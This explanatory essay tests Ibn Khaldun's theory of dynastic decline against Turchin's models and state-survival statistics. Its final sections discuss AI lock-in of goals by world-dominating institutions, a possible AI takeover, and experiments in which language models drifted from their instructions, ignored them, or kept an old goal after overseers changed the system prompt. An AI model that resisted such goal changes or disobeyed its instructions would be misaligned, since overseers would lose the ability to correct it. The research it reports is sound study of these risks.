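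Historians could test the theory by recording when dynasties in countries with many armed tribes lost control of their armies or provinces, as the Abbasids did. It would count against the theory if rulers of the first two generations lost control as often as those of the fourth and fifth, or if tribal attackers of similar strength overthrew young dynasties as often as old ones. These comparisons need many dynasties because Ibn Khaldun claims only what usually happens, which a single exception cannot refute.

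Ibn Khaldun's claim about character is more vulnerable to a single counterexample. He says that princes raised in luxury do not want to rule, and that dynasties very rarely escape the result. Abd al-Rahman III came to power at about 21 and began retaking rebel towns within months. Hired and slave soldiers helped him win, and Ibn Khaldun could count them as the remedy he usually describes for lost cohesion, but they don't explain why a young man from the eighth generation of a palace family set out to use them.

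## Mathematical models and statistical tests of dynastic decline

Turning Ibn Khaldun's theory into a mathematical model makes it easier to refute, because the modeller has to specify what raises asabiyya, what lowers it and by how much. Peter Turchin, a population biologist who turned to history, built such a model in his 2003 book *Historical Dynamics* (he spells the word "asabiya").

### Turchin's frontier model

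The model follows a state's size and the average asabiyya of its people. Cheon and Poghosyan, in *Spiral orbits and oscillations in historical evolution of empires*, restate it as two equations:

dA/dt = cSA(1 − A/h) − a

dS/dt = r(1 − A/(2b))S(1 − S)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which size and asabiyya change over time (t).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The state's size, as territory, population or wealth |
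| S | Average asabiyya, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum) |
| c | How fast a fully cohesive state could grow |
| h | The largest size that the land's resources allow |
| a | A constant loss that the state must make up before it can grow |
| r | How fast asabiyya grows at the frontier |
| b | The distance from the frontier at which asabiyya stops growing |

In the first equation, a state needs both size and cohesion to expand. Growth slows as the state's size approaches h, and if asabiyya is too low, growth can't make up for the loss a, so the state shrinks. In the second equation, asabiyya rises while the state is smaller than 2b and falls once it is larger, because the term in brackets changes from positive to negative.

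Size matters in Turchin's model because he thinks people cooperate most where they face a hostile group, especially one of a different ethnicity or religion. *Metaethnic Frontier Implementation* (2019) summarises his reasoning that as a group grows, its central regions see less conflict with outsiders, so their asabiyya falls and internal divisions increase. The equation can be derived by treating a state as a strip of land with enemies at one end. Asabiyya grows at rate r on the frontier and more slowly further back. At distance b from the frontier it stops growing, and beyond that it declines. If the rate falls linearly with distance, its average over a strip of length A is r(1 − A/(2b)). In a strip of length 2b, the gains near the frontier cancel the losses in the interior.

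The next table traces one rise and fall. The parameter values (c = 1, h = 1, a = 0.03, r = 0.25 and b = 0.2) come from Cheon and Poghosyan's examples, but the starting point is invented. Each figure comes from adding up the changes in steps of one time unit.

| Time | Size (A) | Asabiyya (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 14 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 24 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
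| 46 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Asabiyya (S) peaks at about the time the state passes the critical size of 0.4. The state keeps growing on its remaining cohesion, and by the time it is largest, it has lost more than half of its asabiyya. Ibn Khaldun's five stages follow the same order, since his dynasties look their best after the worst damage. The state then shrinks, and once it is smaller than 0.4 again, its asabiyya starts to recover, but far too slowly to save it. With these values, no state can grow unless S is at least 0.12, and this one disappears with S still at about 0.05.

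The equations have no terms for births, heirs or luxury. A state would keep its asabiyya for a thousand years if it stayed below the critical size, but would begin to lose it under its founder if it passed that size in ten years. If 2b is more than half of h, a state that starts close enough to the balance point settles at a size of 2b and never falls.

Turchin and Ibn Khaldun both expect a tribe that leaves the desert to live in a capital to decline, because the move brings comfort and takes the tribe away from its enemies. If a rich court stayed near a dangerous border, Ibn Khaldun would expect the princes to soften, while Turchin would expect the state to stay united for as long as the border was dangerous. The early Ottomans, who had Byzantium as a neighbour for a century and a half, would be a good case to examine. Turchin also averages asabiyya over everyone in the state, whereas Ibn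 Khaldun is mainly concerned with the ruling group.

Turchin also built a version with many competing groups on a map. CoMSES's *Replica of Turchin's (2003) Metaethnic Frontier model* describes how regions that border another group gain asabiyya, which helps them absorb their neighbours and form an empire. In this version, an empire can lose its cohesion and fall to a rival that gained cohesion at the border. This is closer to Ibn Khaldun's cycle, in which the next dynasty comes from outside.

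### A second resource

In Turchin's two-equation model, a state on its own can rise and fall only once. The physicists Cheon and Poghosyan thought that real states could recover without help from their neighbours, so they added a second non-material resource, "metaasabiya", which consists of a state's religion, science, art and entertainment. They took the idea from Oswald Spengler and Arnold Toynbee, who wrote comparative histories of civilisations and thought that institutions such as a universal religion could support an empire after its early energy had gone. They also see the beginnings of the idea in Ibn Khaldun's description of Arab court culture.

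In the equation for size, S + fR takes the place of S, where R is the new resource and f is its weight relative to asabiyya. They also divide c by 1 + f. R has its own equation:

dR/dt = q(1 − A/(2d))SR(1 − R)

Here q sets the speed of change, and 2d is the size above which culture declines. Cheon and Poghosyan set 2d higher than 2b, so a state's culture can still grow when the state is too large for its asabiyya to grow. Because this equation also includes S, culture grows only if the state has some asabiyya.

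They then ran the model from four starting sizes. The smallest state, at 0.245, rose and fell once. The largest, at 0.405, settled after small fluctuations. Of the two in between, one rose a second time and fell again, and the other recovered and lasted. They compare the kind that lasted to ancient Egypt and the Byzantine Empire.

In this model, the states that last have lost all their asabiyya and depend entirely on R. This closely resembles Ibn Khaldun's claim that an established dynasty can rule by habit, but it partly follows from how the equation for R is written. Once S reaches zero, R can no longer change, so the culture that holds the state together never wears away. Ibn Khaldun would hardly have agreed that habits and court splendour last for ever. Cheon and Poghosyan also did not fit the model to any state's history. With a third quantity and several more parameters, the model could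 produce almost any outcome, so the resemblance of some curves to the histories of Egypt or Byzantium is weak evidence for it.

### Too many heirs

In *Does History Cycle?*, Turchin attributes Ibn Khaldun's cycles to elite overproduction, in which the ruling class grows faster than the income available to it. Its members then compete for posts and money, and the state may break up, even without a frontier or softened heirs. He thinks this took a century or less in Islamic societies, where elite men often had several wives, and two or three centuries in Christian societies, where they had one.

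An example with invented figures shows how this could work. Suppose a ruling family has a fixed income, a generation lasts 25 years, and each man has two sons who grow up and expect an income of their own. The number of men doubles every generation, so after a century there are sixteen times as many, and each receives a sixteenth of what each founder received. If men averaged 1.26 such sons, their number would double only every 75 years, and the same fall in income would take 300 years. Differences of this size in family growth would produce the gap in timing that Turchin describes.

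In Turchin's account, expenses can rise because the number of claimants increases, even if their tastes stay the same. The great-grandsons could be as brave and hard-working as the founder, which might even make things worse if they fought each other for the money. Ibn Khaldun noticed that prosperous dynasties have more children, but he counted this as an early strength and attributed rising expense to each person wanting more.

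Turchin's explanation implies that a ruling group can avoid the decline if it controls its numbers. His example is the Mamluks, who decided how many soldiers to buy, so their elite did not grow on its own. He says the regime was stable enough to survive the Black Death. However, he overstates how far mamluks' sons were excluded from the elite, since some held high command, and the regime's stability did not extend to its sultans' hold on power. The Ottoman practice of killing the sultan's brothers would also fit the explanation, though it limited only the royal family.

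On this view, counting generations makes little sense. Turchin was responding to an article in *The Economist* that had applied Ibn Khaldun's cycle to the Arab uprisings of 2011 because the regimes were about three generations old. He compares such cycles to those of mice and weasels, where the number of weasels is a much better predictor of when the mice will start to die off than the number of years since the last crash. For Egypt, he points to the share of young people with degrees, which rose from under 2% to 10% between 1995 and 2010 in an economy with too few jobs for them. These graduates are a rather different elite from a ruling family, which shows how widely Turchin applies the idea.

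Growing inequality can also cause collapse in a model without generations. Lawson and Oak (2018), in *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states*, treat a state as a game between factions. In each round, the factions that cooperate put their resources into a common pool and divide it according to their power. The powerful get more, which makes them more powerful. A faction can rebel instead, which reduces its resources but increases its power. When the weakest factions rebel, they leave less in the pool for the others, so the next weakest may now do better by rebelling too, and the state can collapse quickly.

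In Lawson and Oak's main example, which had 11 factions, long periods of cooperation alternated with periods of rebellion at fairly regular intervals. They conclude that a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. This resembles Ibn Khaldun's account of a ruler who drives out his kinsmen and takes the glory for himself, but the model does not require the ruler to be proud or afraid. Lawson and Oak list historical cases in support of the model but say they did not test it against data. The regular timing also disappears when they add moderate randomness to the outcomes.

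A dynasty that rises, stagnates and falls in about a century could have outgrown its frontier, had too many heirs or become too unequal, so this pattern alone cannot show that comfort weakened its rulers.

### A forecast for Saudi Arabia

Turchin wanted a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. In *Scientific prediction in historical sociology*, Turchin, Grinin and colleagues (2006) adapted an earlier model of farming states ruled by nomadic elites to modern Saudi Arabia and estimated its parameters from published data. According to the model, the country's debt would become unmanageable in about 5 to 20 years and the state would collapse soon afterwards, which they called the "Ibn Khaldun scenario". In the alternative "IMF scenario", the kingdom would avoid the crisis by reforming its economy and liberalising its politics. They proposed to see which scenario came closer to events over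 the next two decades.

The forecast is based on elite overproduction. The descendants of Abdulaziz, the kingdom's founder, receive allowances from the state. Turchin argues that the dynasty will fall when the number of princes, multiplied by the allowance each requires, exceeds the oil revenue left after the government has spent enough to keep ordinary Saudis content.

The forecast of a fiscal collapse within 20 years failed. The two decades ended in 2026 with the family still in power. Oil mostly sold for more than $100 a barrel from 2011 to mid-2014, and by the end of 2014 the government had cut its debt to less than 2% of GDP. The debt rose after the oil price fell, but in 2024 it was less than a third of GDP, which is moderate by international standards.

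The IMF scenario did not really come true either. The government cut fuel subsidies, introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, but it did not liberalise politics. In 2017 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, a grandson of the founder, detained princes, ministers and businessmen in a luxury hotel until most of them agreed to hand over assets. Ibn Khaldun would have recognised a ruler who takes sole control and confiscates his relatives' wealth, but would have expected this to weaken the dynasty in the long run.

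How much the failure counts against the model depends on the price of oil. Turchin and colleagues said in advance that price changes would alter the date of the collapse, and that they could only roughly estimate some parameters. To judge the model fairly, someone would have to run it again with the actual prices. If it still predicted a collapse before 2026, the model would be wrong, but if it predicted a much later date, the forecast would remain open. Even a correct forecast would have been weak evidence about asabiyya, because the model could produce a collapse from debt and the number of princes alone.

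### Do states become more fragile with age?

Statistics on many states can test a more general claim, that old states are more likely to fall. The usual measure is the hazard rate, the chance that a state which has survived so far will end in the next year. The hazard rate should rise over time if states weaken with age, while a constant rate would mean that a 300-year-old state is in no more danger than a new one.

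Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. They had compiled the lifespans of 324 states between 2000 BC and AD 1800, as team member Luke Kemp explains in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). They repeated the analysis on 291 political units from Seshat, a separate historical database, and found the same pattern.

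Scheffer and colleagues used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study deaths. At each age, it compares the number of states that end with the number still in existence. Suppose 100 states are founded, and 20 end in their first century, 32 in their second and 19 in their third. The risk of ending is 20 out of 100 in the first century, 32 out of 80 in the second and 19 out of 48 in the third, or roughly 20%, 40% and 40%. Fewer states end in the third century than in the second, but the risk is about the same because fewer states remain. These figures are invented, but the researchers found a similar pattern, in which the risk rises and then levels off.

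States age differently from people. According to Washington State University, a person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives much beyond 100. The risk that a state will end levels off with age, so a few states last far longer than the rest. Ibn Khaldun's comparison of a dynasty to a human life therefore fails for old age, though it may have some truth for youth.

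The pattern does fit another part of Ibn Khaldun's theory, his claim that a senile dynasty falls only when someone attacks it. If dynasties became senile at various times in their first two centuries, and attackers came at random, the average risk of falling would rise as more of the surviving dynasties became senile. Once nearly all of them were senile, the risk would level off, because it would depend only on how often attackers came.

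The same curve could have other causes. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that extract wealth from the population, but do not test which is responsible. The risk could also level off through selection. If some states are sturdier than others, the weak ones disappear first, and the average risk among the survivors can stay steady even while each of them weakens.

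The BBC also reports that the rise in risk remained after the researchers left out dynasties. This makes the result harder to use as support for Ibn Khaldun's theory, which is about ruling families. If states without a ruling family also become more fragile, the failings of heirs cannot be the only cause.

The low risk for young states may partly reflect how researchers chose them. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) counts a political unit as a state only if, among other things, its institutions could work without depending on the ruler's charisma. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died might not meet that condition, so the dataset could leave out young states that failed. Chroniclers and archaeologists are also more likely to miss a state that lasted ten years than one that lasted two hundred. If many short-lived states are missing, the true risk in the early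 decades is higher than the recorded risk, and the rise with age is smaller or might disappear. Other databases have similar gaps. For instance, *Cliopatria*, which maps political units over more than five thousand years, compares size and duration only for units that lasted at least 50 years.

The dates are uncertain too. The Byzantine Empire might have ended in 1453, when the Ottomans took Constantinople, or in 1204, when crusaders did. The researchers therefore used both early and late estimates. This helps guard against errors in the dates of individual states, but it does not correct for states missing from the record.

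### The case for a constant risk

An earlier study, Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), concluded that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. He used dates collected by the political scientist Rein Taagepera for empires between 3000 BC and AD 600. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reports that his sample contained 41 empires with a mean lifespan of 220 years, though Kemp gives the sample size as 42.

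A constant hazard rate produces an exponential distribution of lifespans, in which many empires are short-lived and a few last very long. With a mean of 220 years, the chance of ending in any given year is about 1 in 220, or 0.45%. The share of empires that last longer than t years is e^(−t/220), so about 58% last longer than 120 years.

If the risk is constant, about 58% of empires outlast the 120 years that Ibn Khaldun allowed a dynasty. Only about 11% would end between years 100 and 140, whereas under a strict version of his rule most would end in that period. An empire that had reached 120 would also have the same 58% chance of lasting another 120 years as a newly founded one. Ibn Khaldun could explain the empires that outlast his limit as senile ones that nobody had attacked yet, but his theory is harder to reconcile with a senile empire being in no more danger than a vigorous one.

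Forty-one empires are too few to rule out a moderate rise in risk, but a larger sample gave a similar result. In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) used 168 empires and found a mean lifespan of 298 years and a median of 210. If the risk of collapse were constant, lifespans would follow an exponential distribution, whose median is about 69% of its mean, or 207 years here. A statistical test found no significant difference between the data and such a distribution, though, as he says, that does not prove the risk is constant. In an exponential distribution with his mean, about 67% of empires would last longer than 120 years.

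The results may differ from those of Scheffer and colleagues because the studies counted different things. Arbesman and Ciliberti looked at empires, which had already conquered other peoples, while Scheffer and colleagues' dataset also includes smaller states. CSER, the Cambridge research centre behind that dataset, warns that the largest empires may have different survival rates from states in general. Selection could also hide ageing in Arbesman's sample. If every empire grew weaker with age but the most fragile fell early, the two effects could cancel out and make the average risk look constant.

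A few researchers have suggested that the risk falls with age. *Theories and Models* describes Nassim Taleb's idea that things that do not naturally perish, including civilisations, can expect to last longer the longer they have already lasted. If that were true of dynasties, it would be the opposite of what Ibn Khaldun argued. So far, the evidence for states better supports a rising or constant risk, and which of the two it supports depends a good deal on the sample.

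Ciliberti also looked at whether empires shrink before they end. He measured an empire's size by the number of modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to about one and a half times their starting size and stayed that size until they ended. Those that lasted longer usually shrank somewhat towards the end. Ibn Khaldun expects a declining dynasty to lose its outer provinces first. This pattern fits the longer-lived empires but not the others. The measure is crude because an empire could lose a large province without losing all of any modern country.

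### States, dynasties and ruling groups

All these studies use the dates when states began and ended, and none measures cohesion. If one state fell because its generals deserted and another because its united army lost to better cannon, the data record only an end date for each. The first case would support Ibn Khaldun's theory and the second would not, but they count equally in the hazard rate.

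The researchers also disagree about what counts as one state. Ciliberti counts the Roman Empire and the Byzantine Empire as one state each, although each lasted just over a thousand years under many ruling families, but he counts each Chinese dynasty separately. Kemp can count the change from the Roman Republic to the Roman Empire as an end, although the same city ruled the same provinces. His team also made a stricter version of the data, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. That version would not count a coup that replaced one ruling family with another, which is the event that would matter to Ibn Khaldun.

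A dynasty is a family that holds the throne. It can end while the state continues, and it can outlast the ruling group that put it there. A historian could, for example, give the Abbasids a lifespan of 508 years as a dynasty but perhaps a hundred as a ruling group. Conversely, the Mamluks governed Egypt as one ruling group while several families held the throne.

Some researchers study a still smaller unit, the reign. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* describes work with two colleagues on the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to AD 1911. The reigns ended at a constant rate, and half were over within ten years. Most ended with the throne passing to another member of the family, so this result doesn't show that dynasties faced a constant risk of being overthrown. In principle, every emperor could face the same risk of losing his throne while his dynasty became steadily easier to overthrow.

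A test of Ibn Khaldun's theory would need the cause of each dynasty's fall as well as the dates when its rulers lost control of their armies and provinces. If asabiyya fades over the generations, the risk of mutinies, desertions and civil wars should rise with a dynasty's age, even if the risk of a plague or an unusually strong invader does not. Kemp hopes to add the causes of each state's end to his dataset, which would allow at least part of this comparison.

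## What fixed goals would change

All the states in these survival statistics had human rulers, who died or lost power. An AI system might never have to give up power, so past dynasties may be a poor guide to how long its rule would last. The argument that AI could end generational decay starts from the claim that human dictatorships change course mainly when a leader dies.

### Succession in communist regimes

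The economist Bryan Caplan made this claim in a 2008 book chapter on totalitarianism. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005) while writing it, he points out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky, and concludes that "succession is the key to longevity".

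A regime could try to raise its future leaders to believe what its founders believed. Caplan thinks this is hard while freer countries exist. Future leaders have to learn about those countries to keep the regime from falling dangerously behind, but what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. He therefore worried most about a world government, which would have no rivals, and about any technology that solved the problem of succession. In a passage that Econlib (2008) reprints, he gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for another thousand or more, and he admits this is partly guesswork.

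Caplan and Ibn Khaldun both think that founders cannot reliably pass on their commitment, but they expect different results. In the *Muqaddimah*, Ibn Khaldun expects the dynasty to fall. But the Chinese Communist Party gave up much of Mao's programme and is still in power fifty years after his death, and the change may well have helped it survive. So a fixed goal could preserve a regime's aims without making the regime last longer.

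It is also uncertain why the reformers won. Torigian (2023) disagrees with the usual scholarship on the successions to Stalin and Mao in *A Hard Act to Follow*, a podcast about his book *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*. He thinks Khrushchev and Deng beat their rivals by roughly the means named in the book's title. If he is right, their colleagues did not choose them for their ideas, and someone less interested in reform could have won the same way. A succession would then make a regime's aims less predictable, but not necessarily milder. In North Korea, power has passed from father to son twice without a comparable change of course.

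### Storing a goal exactly

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could remove this source of change. They assume that people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. In their view, an institution run by such systems could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, provided it started with most of the world's economic and military power. They say little about how likely this outcome is.

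The argument that an AI system's goals could stay fixed begins with storage. A computer stores an AI model as discrete numbers, so it can detect and repair damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies and, wherever they differ, use the value that most of them share. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error at a given place in a given year. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two have the same error, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, it happens about once in a hundred million. If the computer repairs the damaged copies every year, errors don't build up. In Ibn Khaldun's theory, heirs learn from predecessors who have already lost some of the founder's qualities, so the losses accumulate.

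The same method protects calculations. The computer runs each part of a calculation several times on different hardware and passes on the most common result. The method depends on errors being independent. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would have to spread its copies around the world.

Finnveden and colleagues would store entire minds, because written rules leave too much out. Readers of the Bible, for example, cannot ask the people who wrote it about technologies invented since. A stored AI system could answer questions about cases nobody had foreseen. In Ibn Khaldun's theory, the founder's grandson keeps up the family's customs without knowing which ones matter, and he would be much better off if he could ask the founder.

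AI systems also do not age, and an assassin would have to destroy every copy. However, *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators evidently lose power in some other way, so a ruler who did not age would probably still have to guard against coups. This does not refute Caplan, because the estimate does not cover ideology and a coup brings in a successor just as a death does.

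### Going back to the original

An AI system that governs anything has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals. This would not happen if the goal were completely separate from the rest of the system, such as a formula for scoring outcomes. But human values seem to be mixed up with habits and intuitions, and an AI system's values may be too. Error correction would not prevent the change, because it makes sure that the computer stores and processes its data correctly, and a system could do that and still end up with a different goal.

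Finnveden and colleagues propose resetting the systems to deal with this. When an important decision comes up, the institution starts an unchanged copy of the original system, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks it to decide. It resets the systems that do routine work often, so they have little time to change. Research systems can't be fully reset every day, so copies that have spent less time on the problem check their work and must approve each new design. The institution also tests its systems in simulated crises to see whether they stay loyal. With these measures, the institution is like a dynasty whose founder can inspect every heir himself, however many generations have passed.

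However, the original knows nothing about events since its creation. The more the world has changed, the more the original must learn before it can judge, and the more likely its values are to change as it learns. Whoever briefs it also has a good deal of influence over the decision. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving several copies the same evidence in different orders and letting them discuss it. If the copies still can't agree, or if a well-informed copy reaches a conclusion that less-informed copies firmly reject, a cautious institution could avoid the subject from then on, or even stop all philosophical and technological progress.

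An institution with rivals could hardly keep troubling information away from its AI systems, because it would fall behind any rival that didn't. Caplan's dictators face the same dilemma with their future leaders. The more extreme precautions therefore suit only an institution that already dominates the world.

### Votes among copies

Systems might also change at random, each in its own way. The institution could then have several of them judge the same question and follow the majority. If five independent copies are each wrong 10% of the time, at least three of them are wrong together only 0.86% of the time:

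10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

The terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five copies are wrong. The calculation assumes that the copies make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for copies of the same system. If a flaw in the original makes all five give the same wrong answer in the same cases, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single copy.

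The truth might lie between these extremes. In the third column of the table, all the copies make half of their errors together and the other half independently.

| Copies voting | All errors independent | Half the errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 10% |

If half the errors are shared, a vote among five copies removes nearly all the errors that voting can remove, and adding six more copies makes almost no difference. But voting increases errors when the copies are usually wrong. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five independent copies is wrong 68% of the time.

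A shared flaw is also harder to notice, because the copies all give the same answers. Ibn Khaldun's tribesmen could turn to another branch of the family when one line failed. An institution made up of copies has no such replacement unless it also keeps systems of a different design.

### What remains uncertain

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and outside threats solid. They are less sure about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goal its designers intend. In 2023 they said that nobody had solved it. As of 2026, no method reliably gives a model a chosen goal. A model could behave well in training and tests for reasons that lead it to act differently elsewhere. If its developers got the goal wrong, error correction would preserve the wrong goal.

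They think a lasting institution would only need to solve an easier version of the alignment problem. Its AI systems would not need to be smarter than people, and with no competitors, it could use slow and expensive methods, such as studying a system's internal workings for years before giving it any power. But this assumes that somebody comes to dominate the world before anyone loses control of a badly aligned system. If the loss of control comes first, they think the likely result is a world ruled by AI systems with goals that nobody chose.

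Their other main doubt is about drift. They think an institution could probably eliminate the sources of drift it wanted to, but they admit they cannot list every possible source, let alone rule each one out. They also say that all institutions that kept thinking about ethics might end up with similar values, whatever values they started with. In that case, an institution could keep an unusual goal only by refusing to think about it.

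They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years if it remained on Earth, because it could stagnate. That would be a strange answer to Ibn Khaldun, because it would make permanent his fourth-stage ruler's habit of copying his predecessors. It might work, since there would be no outsiders left to attack the civilisation.

### The same weights, a different judgement

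Even a perfectly stored goal has to be applied to particular cases. A language model's output depends on its weights and its context, which is all the text it is processing, including its instructions and the record of what it has done so far. Two exact copies with different contexts can reach different decisions. They may differ even with the same context, because most systems' output is partly random.

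Suppose the founder of a dynasty leaves behind an AI system with the goal of protecting his family. A century later, two of his great-grandsons claim the throne, and the founder never said which branch of the family should come first. One copy of the system has spent years at the elder cousin's court and another at the younger cousin's, and each concludes that supporting its own prince is the best way to protect the family. The two copies are now on opposite sides of a civil war, even though neither copy's weights have changed and both are still pursuing the founder's goal.

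The institution could ask a freshly reset copy to settle the dispute. If everyone agreed to accept its answer, that might be enough to prevent the war. But if the founder never considered the question, the stored goal may not contain an answer, and the copy's decision might depend on how somebody had summarised the two claims. Finnveden and colleagues treat a judgement that changes with the order of the arguments as a possible sign of drift. Here it could also mean that the goal was never precise enough.

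### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have begun to test how well current language models keep to a goal during a long task. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, to tell a model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They designed the market so that no investment served both goals. For 30 simulated quarters of trading, the model received emails and news articles that pushed it towards the other goal but never directly ordered it to change.

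Each model's drift score was the share of its budget it put into the right stocks when nobody was pushing it, minus the share it put there under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gave a score of 0.2. When the instructions just stated the goal, models told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. When the instructions added that this was the model's only goal, most of the drift disappeared.

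In a harder version, the models were told to pursue profit first, as a means of cutting emissions later, and then to switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought across 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words), although it sometimes failed to sell all its old stocks. This is impressive, but if the runs are treated as alike, 240 without drift in buying are still compatible with a drift rate of about one in 80. That rate would be far too high for an institution that had to last thousands of years and could not correct its mistakes.

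Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the earlier trading with a meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift went away, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the model's own earlier replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of replies. They concluded that models tend to continue whatever pattern of behaviour is in their context, although most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. The result is a little like Ibn Khaldun's view that character follows custom, except that an AI system loses its customs as soon as someone clears its context.

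Newer models resist this kind of pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the 30-step test with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, and only GPT-4o mini showed more than minor drift. They then had the other models continue for 10 more steps from the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept drifting. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal in their instructions. The weights of the models that drifted had not changed, so exact storage would not have prevented the drift.

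Some models also failed in the opposite way, by keeping a goal after the people in charge had changed it. After the models had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The profit goal was not fixed in the strict sense, because it came from the earlier part of the context and would presumably have gone if the researchers had deleted that part.

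The results also depend on the task. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which the models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed their instructions for 45 steps. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini in this test, only Qwen3-235B still showed much drift. Each experiment had only five runs, so small differences mean little. Many people would also want a hospital's AI system to fail this test, because treating the sickest first, which counted as drift, is better than following the instructions.

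Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, studied conflicts between a model's instructions and the values it seemed to have from training. They gave three models a series of 12 programming tasks, with instructions that favoured one value over another, and ran each experiment ten times. In some runs, they added code comments supporting the other value. When told to pass on users' data without making it anonymous, GPT-5 mini obeyed if there were no such comments, but disobeyed almost every time if there were comments supporting privacy. It hardly ever disobeyed instructions to protect privacy. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern, but xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes disobeyed instructions to protect privacy when the comments supported usefulness.

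One of these experiments shows when voting would help. The instructions told the models to make a payment program fast by skipping a security check, and the comments argued for doing the check. Grok Code Fast 1 disobeyed at every step in one of its ten runs and never in the other nine, so a vote would have overruled the odd run. GPT-5 mini started by obeying, but by the ninth step it was disobeying in all ten runs, so a vote among those copies would have gone unanimously against the instructions.

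These experiments are only indirect evidence about fixed goals. Most of the goals came from instructions, which are more like a ruler's orders to an official than the official's own ambitions, and all the models tested already have successors. The tasks were also short and offered only two options at each step. If anything, the programming experiments suggest that values from training can last longer than instructions, which gives some support to Finnveden and colleagues. But the developers probably did not intend their models to disobey an instruction because of a comment in a file, so values that last do not always produce the behavior that developers wanted.

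### Would copies need asabiyya?

Even if goals could last, Ibn Khaldun would ask what held the regime together. In his theory, a chief needs asabiyya because his followers are separate people, each with a reason to save himself. Suppose an army consisted of AI copies whose only goal was to keep a certain dynasty on the throne. Losing one copy would matter only if it made the dynasty less safe, so no copy would have a private reason to run away. Identical copies with the same information could also all expect each other to choose the highest number in the game that Bastian's students played after sharing pain, even if the copies had not suffered together first.

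Whether copies with the same fixed goal stay united depends on what the goal refers to. "Keep this dynasty in power" means the same thing to every copy, but each copy would take "keep me in power" to refer to itself. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that exact simulations of a human brain could come into conflict because each would want its own happiness. An ambitious founder who copied himself to solve the succession problem would create worse rivals than his cousins, because the copies would be as able as he was and have exactly as good a claim to the throne. Ibn Khaldun would probably have expected them to fight, as equally matched families in a tribe do.

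Copies could also quarrel without being selfish. One that governs Syria and one that governs Egypt might each be convinced that the dynasty needs more soldiers in its own province. They share a goal, but they have seen different things and the number of soldiers is limited. Finnveden and colleagues worry that if different parts of an institution interpret its values separately, they will end up with slightly different values and come into conflict, so they prefer a central source of interpretation that all the others follow. This is close to Ibn Khaldun's argument that a state needs one person in control. A regime of copies might therefore have little use for asabiyya and still need something like royal authority.

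A regime that depended on anyone besides its own copies would again have to reconcile separate interests. If people still ran its power stations and chip factories, it would have to pay them, frighten them or win their loyalty, and they could desert it as a ruler's clients do. AI systems with different goals, perhaps from different developers, would pose the same problem. Finnveden and colleagues avoid it by assuming that loyal AI systems do all the essential work, from fighting to producing energy, which would rule out a coup by the regime's own supporters.

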